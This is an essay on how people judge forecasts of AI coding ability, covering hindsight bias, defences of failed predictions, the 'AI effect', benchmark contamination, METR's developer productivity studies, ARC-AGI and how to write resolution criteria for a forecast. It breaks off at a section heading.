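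A surprising result increases hindsight bias only if people find an explanation that makes sense of it, according to Roese and Vohs. There is a very good explanation for AI's progress in coding, since there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can often check the answer. This may well be correct, and Frey and Osborne gave part of it in 2013. But it also makes the last few years look more predictable than they were, so anyone who finds it obvious should check whether they said so in 2016. Roese and Vohs don't object to learning from results. A programmer can reasonably use the explanation to predict what AI will do next, but can't fairly blame earlier forecasters for not knowing how things would turn out.

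### How large is hindsight bias?

Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had called the effect small after finding a correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, but that is roughly 0.35 standard deviations, close to the later estimate. Guilbault and colleagues also found that the effect was smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and no smaller in experiments designed to reduce it.

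Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no reliable difference in their planned comparisons, though the effect was 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression and has a nearly identical summary, so both may come from the same project. Chen's and Seda's teams each repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore an ending they know, so neither result shows how well people remember their own forecasts.

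Nobody seems to have repeated the Nixon experiment with forecasts about AI, although it would be easy to do. AI Digest has forecasts from 421 people for SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks, made around the start of 2025, and could ask those people what they remember predicting. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect AI forecasters' memories to be modestly biased. Forecasters who wrote down their predictions can check their memories against them.

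### Explaining away a failed forecast

People who remember a forecast correctly can still argue that its failure doesn't count. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years and went back to those who had been wrong. Some experts had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. After the party lost power, they tended to reply that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Experts who had expected white minority rule to continue in South Africa tended to credit its end to two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

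Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes seven such defences. The programmer who predicted in 2022 that no AI system would fix a bug in an unfamiliar codebase before 2030 could use any of them:

| Defence | What the programmer might say |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I was assuming that companies would keep spending what they spent in 2022." |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen reasoning models." |
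| Almost right | "Without one lucky advance in training, agents would still be getting stuck." |
| Wrong only on timing | "I always said AI would get there. It just came sooner." |
| An unpredictable subject | "Nobody can forecast AI, so my mistake means nothing." |
| The right mistake | "It was better to be too sceptical than to help companies sell hype." |
| Bad luck | "I gave it a 10% chance, and unlikely things happen." |

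Any of these replies could be true. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecast that assumed steady spending isn't simply wrong if spending soars. Tetlock therefore didn't treat every defence as a sign of bias, but he was more suspicious of the pattern. Experts who had been more confident were more likely to defend themselves, and those who relied heavily on the defences tended not to become less confident afterwards. Tetlock calls a situation in which no result can correct anyone's theory an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", according to Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), a summary of one of his talks.

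The timing defence is especially weak for a milestone forecast, because the forecast is about when the milestone will be reached. People who expect too much progress can use the defence too. It could have excused Herbert Simon's forecast in 1985, when machines still couldn't do all human work, and in every year since.

Some defences of a wrong forecast can be checked with arithmetic. For example, AI Digest's respondents could blame their low revenue forecast on the survey's outdated starting figure, but the outdated figure explains only part of their error.

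How far experts change their minds depends partly on how they think. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. He calculated how much each surprise should have changed the experts' beliefs. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on Tetlock's book, reports that foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. If a failed forecast should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Many experts also claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less than hedgehogs.

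The best-known story about people becoming more committed after a failed prediction is now very doubtful. *When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) is about a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue believers. The psychologists and their hired observers joined the group under false pretences. They reported that when no flood came, members who had waited together began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people relieve by changing a belief or finding new support for it.

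Using newly opened archives, Thomas Kelly found in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, that Martin recanted, and that the members soon gave up their beliefs and drifted apart. The researchers had also interfered. Henry Riecken, a co-author of *When Prophecy Fails*, had posed as a spiritual authority, and the team had invented psychic messages. Other evidence supports cognitive dissonance, though a standard experiment on it also failed to give the expected result when 39 laboratories repeated it in 2024. The story of the flood is no reason to think that AI sceptics, or people who keep predicting superhuman AI within two years, believe more strongly after each failed prediction.

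### "That's not thinking"

Tetlock's experts were defending their forecasts. The AI effect is about the task, and people who never forecast anything can show it. The writer Pamela McCorduck described it in *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI that draws on interviews with the field's founders. She wrote that whenever someone made a computer do something new, such as play good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'".

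The computer scientist Larry Tesler had made a similar remark around 1970. Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as Tesler's Theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later complained that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

The two versions describe different habits. Hofstadter's wording fits the way labels change in a research field. Once a technique works, people stop calling it AI, much as they stopped calling compilers automatic programming. Tesler was talking about people who think intelligence is what makes humans special, and who must therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. Someone who really holds that view isn't moving the goalposts when a machine passes another test, because they never accepted that any test could settle the matter, though they should have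 said so at the start.

Hofstadter's is one of the few well-documented cases of someone judging the same task before and after a machine mastered it. In his 1979 book he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in a full match the following year.

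Hofstadter had linked chess to general intelligence and later dropped the link. Although this looks like moving the goalposts, he openly admitted that he had changed his mind, and Deep Blue played by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is evidence that he had been wrong about what chess requires. He was also open to being convinced by later systems, and said in 2023 that language models had shaken his long-held belief that machines were very far from human thought.

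### Does reading about AI change people's standards?

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, who named their finding after the AI effect, tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. In the first, people rated humans and AI on 20 attributes and scored humans higher on every one. The gap was small for what Santoro and Monin called shared attributes, such as using logic or language, and large for what they called distinctive ones, such as having a personality, morality or relationships.

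They then divided about 800 people into two groups. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, one group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The AI group rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than the tree group did.

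The two groups differed only in what they read, so the article must have changed some people's answers. New critics replacing old ones can't explain a difference like this. But the question people answered was some way from the usual accusation that they move the goalposts. Nobody in the study had said beforehand that a machine with a particular attribute would count as intelligent or human. The attributes also stayed in the same categories throughout, whereas the AI effect is supposed to happen when a machine acquires an ability that people had thought was uniquely human. The article may only have made readers think about how people differ from machines. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop adjusting their views.

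Studies of art have found similar results. In an experiment in *Moving the Goal Posts*, some people rated a sculpture made by AI before rating one made by a person. Compared with people who had seen only human work, they gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI when they rated the second sculpture. The same study found that reviewers on Reddit's art forums and the website Artnet began to value such criteria more after ChatGPT's release. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people like the same artwork less when it is labelled as made by AI, especially if they believe that only humans can be creative. That fits the idea that people are protecting something, but people can dislike AI art without changing their standards.

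Other experiments have found that contact with humanlike machines can make people see less difference between humans and machines. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes one in which participants saw an emotional, dancing robot and afterwards regarded people as less human. When the researchers said the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed. *AI-induced dehumanization* attributes the first result to assimilation, in which people see the robot and humans as more alike, so their opinion of the robot's mind rises and their opinion of other people's minds falls. *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, recounts another study, in which exposure to ChatGPT led people to question whether the human mind is unique in what it can do and even in what it can feel. So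 people don't always respond to learning that AI can do something by finding a new reason why humans are special.

### When failures become rare

A standard can also drift without anyone having a motive to change it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very blue to very purple, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at about half for one group and fell from 50% to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money for consistent answers.

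The same thing happened with less trivial judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people began to reject proposals they would have approved before. In 2022 Devine and colleagues extended the finding in a preregistered experiment with 419 young women. As the share of thin bodies in a series of pictures increased, the women began to judge bodies of ordinary size as overweight.

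If this happens with coding agents, people will count more things as failures as the agents improve. A reviewer who once used "failure" for code that wouldn't run may start to use it for a badly chosen name or an unnecessary file. Complaints could then stay as common as ever while the agents got much better, and reviewers could all sincerely believe their standards hadn't changed. This is conjecture, since Levari's team didn't study software.

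The effect probably applies to some judgements about code more than others. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that it depends on feedback. When they told participants after each answer whether it was correct, people became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue as blue dots grew rare, the opposite of the original result. Programmers get this kind of feedback on whether code runs and passes its tests, so their standard for "it works" should be fairly stable. They get much less feedback on whether code is well designed.

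### The same people or different critics?

The chorus of critics McCorduck described can change its demands when its members change. Suppose there are 90 sceptics about AI coding. Thirty would be convinced by a system that writes a short function, 30 by one that fixes a bug in an unfamiliar project, and 30 by one that builds a working product from a brief description. The first 30 stop objecting once AI can write functions, and the next 30 stop once it can fix bugs. Someone who reads one sceptical article at each stage will see the demands grow from a function to a bug fix to a whole product, even though no sceptic has changed their standard.

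If all 90 had instead begun by demanding a function and moved on to a harder test each time AI passed the last, the reader would see the same articles. A history of what "people" said about chess, conversation and code fits both cases, and most evidence for the AI effect is history of this kind.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people which result would convince them, and of what, then ask the same people again after AI had achieved some of those results. Because people change their minds for many reasons, researchers would also need to compare them with participants whose tests AI hadn't passed. Suppose AI passes the tests chosen by 100 participants, and 40 of them now demand something harder. If 30 out of 100 participants whose tests AI hasn't passed have also raised their demands, only about ten of the 40 changes can be attributed to AI's success. Even that figure would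 be uncertain, since people who choose easy tests may differ from people who choose hard ones.

A better experiment could use the fact that many people don't know what AI can already do. In 2017, Meikle's participants predicted that several things computers had already done were still years away. Researchers could ask people what test AI would have to pass to convince them, and keep only those who don't know that AI has already passed the test they named. They would tell a randomly chosen half of this group that AI has passed, then ask the whole group again what would convince them. Any difference between the halves would be due to the news. Researchers could also ask people to recall their original test, to learn whether those who changed it knew that they had.

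The existing surveys don't do this. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same experts repeatedly, but it mostly asks them what will happen and when, and much less about what they would conclude from it. AI Impacts asks similar questions of a new sample of researchers each time, so its results can change without any individual changing their standards.

For now, the best evidence about individuals comes from people who publicly committed to a prediction. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months later GPT-4 got an A on one of them, and Caplan wrote that he now expected to lose. He didn't change his standard by claiming that his exams had never tested understanding. But people who make public bets may be unusually willing to admit mistakes, and a bet makes it hard to change the terms.

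In 2022 Gary Marcus listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, and offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just gluing together existing libraries. If AI can do three of them by then, anyone will be able to compare Marcus's response with his original list.

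## When is it right to change the standard?

Someone who accuses an AI critic of moving the goalposts usually argues like this:

1. The critic said that any system able to do X would have ability A.
2. An AI system has done X.
3. The critic still denies that it has A.
4. So the critic is evading the result.

Even when the first three statements are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A teacher who learns that the exam answers leaked the night before is right to withhold the certificates, even if every pupil passed. The critic may likewise have learned something about X that makes it weaker evidence. Often the first three statements aren't all true, because the critic never made such a promise or the system did something easier than X.

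### How much does a pass prove?

Most AI tests are proxies. They measure something that is easy to score, in the hope that it goes together with the ability people care about. How much a pass proves depends on how often a system without the ability would pass as well. One can write this as a ratio:

P(X | A) / P(X | not A)

Suppose a system with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time and a system without it 10% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 9, so someone who started at even odds should be 90% sure after a pass that the system has the ability. Now suppose the answers turn out to have been online, so that a system without the ability would pass 60% of the time. The ratio drops to 1.5 and the same person should be only 60% sure, so withdrawing the original conclusion is a correction.

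Something like this has happened to the SWE-bench benchmarks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models given only the text of a bug report can name the faulty file far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects. This suggests the models have memorised some of the material. The paper also cites an estimate that leaked solutions and weak tests inflated scores severalfold.

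Tests can also be too strict. Programmers wrote the tests in these benchmarks to check one particular change, and OpenAI points out that such tests can reject a correct fix that works differently. A critic who mentions the weak tests should also mention the strict ones.

An objection about cost or human help is fair if it bears on what the critic originally claimed. High cost is a fair objection from someone who said that AI couldn't compete with paid programmers, but not from someone who said that it couldn't do the task at any price. Similarly, OpenAI's agents often need human help with long tasks, which matters a great deal if the claim was about agents working alone, but much less if it was about what a programmer can do with an agent.

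### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug as fixed when the new code passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (one of the programmers responsible for it) also reads the code and decides whether to accept it. To compare the two standards, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them who or what had written each fix.

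The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted 68% as a full score. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automated tests. Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some fixes because they were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

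Someone who said a high score on SWE-bench Verified would show professional skill at fixing bugs can therefore reasonably take that back. But the study doesn't show that the models lacked the skill. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. METR also thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a critic can't assume maintainers would reject half the fixes by Claude Fable 5.

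The maintainers did not accept every human fix, even though their projects had already adopted that code. A sceptic therefore can't reasonably demand that they accept every AI fix.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's 2025 randomised trial has tempted both sides to change their standards. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

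For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers' average forecast amounts to about 46 minutes with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning expected about 37 minutes. The actual time was 71 minutes, but after the study the developers believed it had been 48. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was specifically about how AI would affect the time.

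Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed down developers who had used Cursor before by about as much as those who hadn't. So an enthusiast who had promised large time savings can't easily blame the result on inexperience with the tools, even though only 44% of the developers had used Cursor. The objection that these developers knew their projects unusually well has more support, because AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. An enthusiast who makes this objection should also expect AI to save time in new or unfamiliar code. Michels and colleagues make almost the same conjecture and describe an experiment that could refute it.

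Sceptics have less reason to quote the trial as proof that AI slows programmers down. The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, and Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other projects or later models. But the trial does give everyone reason to put less trust in developers' impressions of their own speed, including the impression that AI is a waste of time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR also said the data were unreliable. Many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One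 developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment. It had evidence for the problem from the developers themselves, said that the problem probably made the estimated speed-up too small, and published the estimates anyway. This makes it harder for a sceptic to say that METR was making excuses for AI, or for an enthusiast to say that it was refusing to admit a speed-up. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, found people citing the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only the ten returning developers, and TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculated a speed-up of only 6% across the whole sample.

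When METR asked people directly, the numbers were much larger. In a survey from May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Part of the gap between speed and value may come from which tasks people choose once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguishes time saved on tasks people would have done anyway from time saved on tasks they choose because AI is available. For example, a programmer who would never have spent ten hours drawing charts by hand may now have an agent draw them in one. The charts take a tenth of the time, but the programmer hasn't saved nine hours that week. This speed-up therefore doesn't prove a claim that AI would save time on tasks people would have done anyway.

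In November METR avoided some of these problems by giving everyone the same task and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is evidence that newer models help more, at least with making one training script run faster. The study didn't compare either model with working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the result of the 2025 trial has reversed.

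### New predictions or new excuses?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos distinguished two ways a theory can change after a bad result. In a progressive research programme, the change leads to new predictions that could fail. In a degenerating one, it only accounts for the failure. *Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post by gus1365199, applies this distinction to AI and illustrates it with two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding smaller circles to their model, which explained the movements they had already seen but predicted nothing new.

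The programmer who now says that fixing bugs was never real programming may or may not be right to change the standard, depending on whether the new one comes with a risky prediction. An example is "Real programming is deciding what to build, so in 2028 agents will still be unable to turn a vague request into a product that customers keep using." Without the prediction about 2028, the statement only protects the programmer's opinion.

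The ARC-AGI series is a harder case, because its designers have announced a new test each time AI did well on the last one. The AI researcher François Chollet created the first test in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he meant his puzzles to be easy for people without special knowledge.

| Test | Launched | Best AI score at first | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
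| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 5% | about 80% in late 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | early 2025 | under 5% | close to human level about a year later |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 70.3% on the standard setup by November 2026 |

The designers anticipated the common objection that models may have memorised the answers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report the best scores only on unpublished puzzles, which makes memorisation less likely. When they launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover, they also said that a near-perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence (AGI), so they aren't moving the goalposts when they now decline to call a high-scoring model AGI.

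They were less consistent about the first test. In 2019 Chollet argued that it could measure a human-like form of general intelligence, but after AI did well on it he emphasised how simple it was. He may have been right that it was simple, but the criticism would have been more convincing if he had made it before AI did well.

gus1365199 considers the series progressive because each version names abilities that AI still lacks and tests for them. That is only partly persuasive. Designers who pick puzzles that current models can't solve learn little when those models fail. They take a real risk when they predict what later models will find difficult, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one such prediction. The organisation had expected that AI would still need more moves than people to work out a game, even once it could win. Given a setup suited to OpenAI's models,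 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed and called the result a milestone.

If passing one test is never enough, the series of tests could also go on forever. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and says that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people. By that definition, the test designers should concede that AI has reached AGI once they can no longer devise a fair test on which people learn more efficiently than AI.

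Enthusiasts have instead disputed the test conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the standard setup for discarding a model's private reasoning after every move and dropping its oldest moves when the record of play became too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated the benchmark. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on that score.

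OpenAI had a good reason to prefer the second setup. It had argued for that setup before Astra's result came out, and its own products work that way. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. But the 99.9% score doesn't support the announcement about AGI, because a perfect score was never meant to prove AGI. The 99.9% also can't be compared directly with earlier models' scores on the standard setup.

A sceptic who treats 62.7% as far below human level makes a different mistake. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would score 100%. The score depends on how few moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games.

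### Was AI writing 90% of the code?

Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake to moving the goalposts, by claiming that a forecast has come true when it failed its own test. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* traces his later statements. In September Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

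So a forecast about code in general became one about selected companies, and then about some of their teams. Amodei probably wouldn't have narrowed it if AI had been writing 90% of the code everywhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, charitably judged the forecast as if it had always been about Anthropic and still thought it was wrong. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic's staff added to shared projects, though the share might be close to 90% if it included every script that someone ran once and threw away.

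Some of Amodei's critics were also unfair. He had said from the start that programmers would still have to decide on the overall design, so Anthropic's not dismissing 90% of its engineers doesn't show that he was wrong. He had also said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after a year. Redwood expected it to take 9 to 15 months in total for AI to write 90% of the code at Anthropic, which would make his error there less than a year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

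Even if the forecast of 90% were correct, it would be a poor guide to productivity. Redwood guessed that reaching 90% would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code that is hardly worth having. Somebody still has to check that code, and Michels and colleagues cite data from development teams in which the time spent on code review had risen by 441%. Redwood gave its reason while it still believed the forecast had failed, so the reason doesn't depend on whether the forecast was right. A sceptic who says that the share of code was never a good measure is therefore not necessarily making an excuse, though it might seem that way.

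### A test for both sides

Four questions help to decide whether someone has changed a standard fairly:

1. What exactly did they say before the result, and did they say that it would be enough?
2. Would they make the same objection if the result had gone the other way?
3. Has anyone checked the objection, and if not, how could they?
4. What future result would prove the new standard or theory wrong?

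A sceptic who no longer trusts SWE-bench Verified can point to the maintainers' reviews, but should say what share of AI fixes maintainers would have to accept to change the sceptic's mind. An enthusiast who dismisses the 2025 trial because the tools were old should also stop quoting speed-ups measured with tools of the same age, and predict how much time AI will save in the next trial. If neither can answer the fourth question, both can keep their opinions whatever AI does next.

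## How should a forecast about an AI coding task be written?

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that the industry was six to twelve months away from AI handling most software engineering from end to end, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The twelve months end in January 2027, but it will be hard to judge whether he was right, because "most" could refer to tasks, working hours or lines of code. "Handling" could also mean either that agents can do the work or that companies let them do it.

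The claim "AI will soon replace a mid-level developer on real projects" has the same faults. Before people can usefully put a probability on it, they need resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a forecast question.

### From a claim to a question

"Replace" could mean that an agent can do the developer's work, or that companies employ fewer developers as a result. These could happen years apart, and employment also depends on how much software people want to buy. The question developed here is only about whether an agent can do the work.

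Whoever chooses the tasks can decide the result, so someone without a stake should draw them at random. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did something similar for office work in general in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, deriving more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne used, and collecting over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from experienced workers. But O\*NET describes occupations in general terms, so a question about real projects needs tasks that companies have just assigned to their developers. Because those tasks are new, no model can have seen their solutions in training.

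The choice of human comparison matters as much. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* measures the length of a task by how long it would take an engineer with the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. This is a sensible measure of difficulty but too lenient for a claim about replacement, because the developer an agent would replace knows the project. That developer probably also uses AI, so an agent that can only match people working without their usual tools can't yet replace them.

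The limit on cost also depends on the claim. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have a public bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, because they want to know what is technically feasible. A system that expensive wouldn't replace a developer, so a forecast about replacing developers should limit the cost to the developer's pay.

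Perfection is the wrong standard for reliability. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so a pass mark of 90% would fail the developers as well. It is better to compare the share of the agent's work that reviewers accept with the share of the developers' work. Chance affects both shares, so the rules need a margin and enough tasks. Suppose reviewers accept 68% of the developers' work in the long run, and an agent passes if it comes within five percentage points of them:

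| Number of tasks | Chance that an equally good agent passes | Chance that an agent ten points worse passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 30% |
| 400 | 94% | 7% |

These figures treat every result as independent. Requiring a second pass on 400 new tasks lowers the 94% to about 87% and the 7% to about 0.5%. This protects against lucky passes, which become more likely when an organiser tests many agents.

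### The finished question

On what date will an AI system first pass this test?

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Organiser | A research group that neither sells AI nor takes money from companies that do. |
| Tasks | Each June and December from June 2027, the organiser draws 400 tasks at random from those that 20 software companies have just assigned to developers with three to six years of paid experience. The company expects each task to take between half a day and two weeks. |
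| Systems | Any system that an ordinary company can buy on the day of the draw. It may combine several models or agents, but the same setup must do every task. |
| Comparison | The assigned developers do the same tasks in their usual way, with any AI tools they like. |
| Tools | The system can use the internet, run programs and read everything the developer can read, except the developer's work on the task. |
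| Cost and time | The system must finish within the time the company expected the task to take, and cost no more than the developer's pay for that time. |
| Attempts | One submission, then up to two revisions in response to reviewers' comments. Developers get the same. |
| Human help | Staff may answer the system's questions for up to 15 minutes per task. They may not write code or suggest a solution. |
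| Review | Two of the project's maintainers decide whether they would accept each version, without knowing who wrote it. A third decides if they disagree. Work that destroys data or gets around a security control fails. |
| Pass mark | Reviewers accept the system's work on a share of tasks no more than five percentage points below the developers' share. The system must repeat this on a second draw of 400 tasks within three months. The date of the first draw counts. |
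| Judges | A sceptic and an enthusiast choose one judge each, and those two choose a third. They settle disputes about the rules and may not bet on the result. |
| Deadline | The last draw is in December 2032. A government ban or a deliberate slowdown doesn't extend it. |
| If the test stops | The judges have a year to find another organiser who will follow the same rules. If they fail, forecasts about the missing draws are void, and forecasts about earlier draws still count. |

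The test is imaginary and would be expensive. A company could run a small version on 50 of its own tasks if it accepted a higher risk of a wrong answer.

A forecaster might answer on 5 December 2026 with these quantiles, which are only an example:

| Chance that a system has passed | By the draw in |
|---|---|
| 10% | December 2027 |
| 25% | June 2028 |
| 50% | June 2029 |
| 75% | December 2031 |

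The forecaster also gives a 20% chance that no system passes by the deadline, so the date by which they give a 90% chance of a pass falls after it. The record should include a dated starting point, such as the 35% of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents, working alone, completed in October 2026.

The organiser can publish the share of accepted work after every draw, so people can start judging the forecast before 2029. Redwood Research's analysis of an Anthropic prediction shows how useful such early evidence can be. In March 2025 Anthropic said it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood gave this a chance of about 6% and proposed calling it false if AI was still obviously incapable of such work at the start of July 2027. It also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, by September 2026 agents should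 usually be able to complete randomly chosen engineering tasks that would take a person many months. OpenAI's figure for October is far below that. The figure comes from a different company, and Anthropic never endorsed Redwood's timeline, but it is a good reason to doubt the prediction before its deadline.

Redwood also had to guess what probability Anthropic had in mind. "We expect" sounded like more than 50%, while other statements used words like "could". A table of quantiles gives the probabilities explicitly, so readers don't have to infer them from the wording.

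### What will the answer mean?

The question settles a date and nothing else. When making the forecast, the forecaster should also write down what they will conclude from each answer. For example:

> If a system passes by the deadline, I will accept that AI can do the work that companies like these assign to mid-level developers, and I will put the chance that these companies employ at least a quarter fewer such developers at the end of 2035 than in 2026 at 60%. A pass won't convince me that AI can decide what to build. If no system passes, I will accept that I overestimated how well AI handles ordinary company work and put the chance of that drop in employment at 10% instead. I will set the result aside only if the tasks leaked, the reviewers could tell who had written what, or the judges find that someone broke the rules.

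These numbers have to agree with the forecast. The forecaster gives an 80% chance of a pass, so their probability today that the companies will cut those jobs should be

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

If they actually believe 30%, at least one of their numbers is wrong. If they would say 60% after either answer, the test gives them no evidence about jobs, and they shouldn't later cite it as if it did.

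This second record prevents moved goalposts better than a date alone because it states a conclusion in advance, and people move the goalposts by withholding a conclusion. The programmer's 2022 forecast about bug fixing can show that they were wrong about the date, but not whether their later reply broke a promise. With the second record, the forecaster also has to list acceptable excuses before knowing whether they will need one.

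Stating in advance what a pass wouldn't show also protects honest sceptics. Someone who wrote in 2026 that passing the test wouldn't show that AI can decide what to build can repeat this in 2029 without looking evasive. People may still find a flaw in the test that nobody foresaw, but readers can see that the objection is new and judge it on its merits.

Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that success on eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general (the G in AGI), but they didn't write down what each would conclude if AI managed only seven.

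### How questions go wrong

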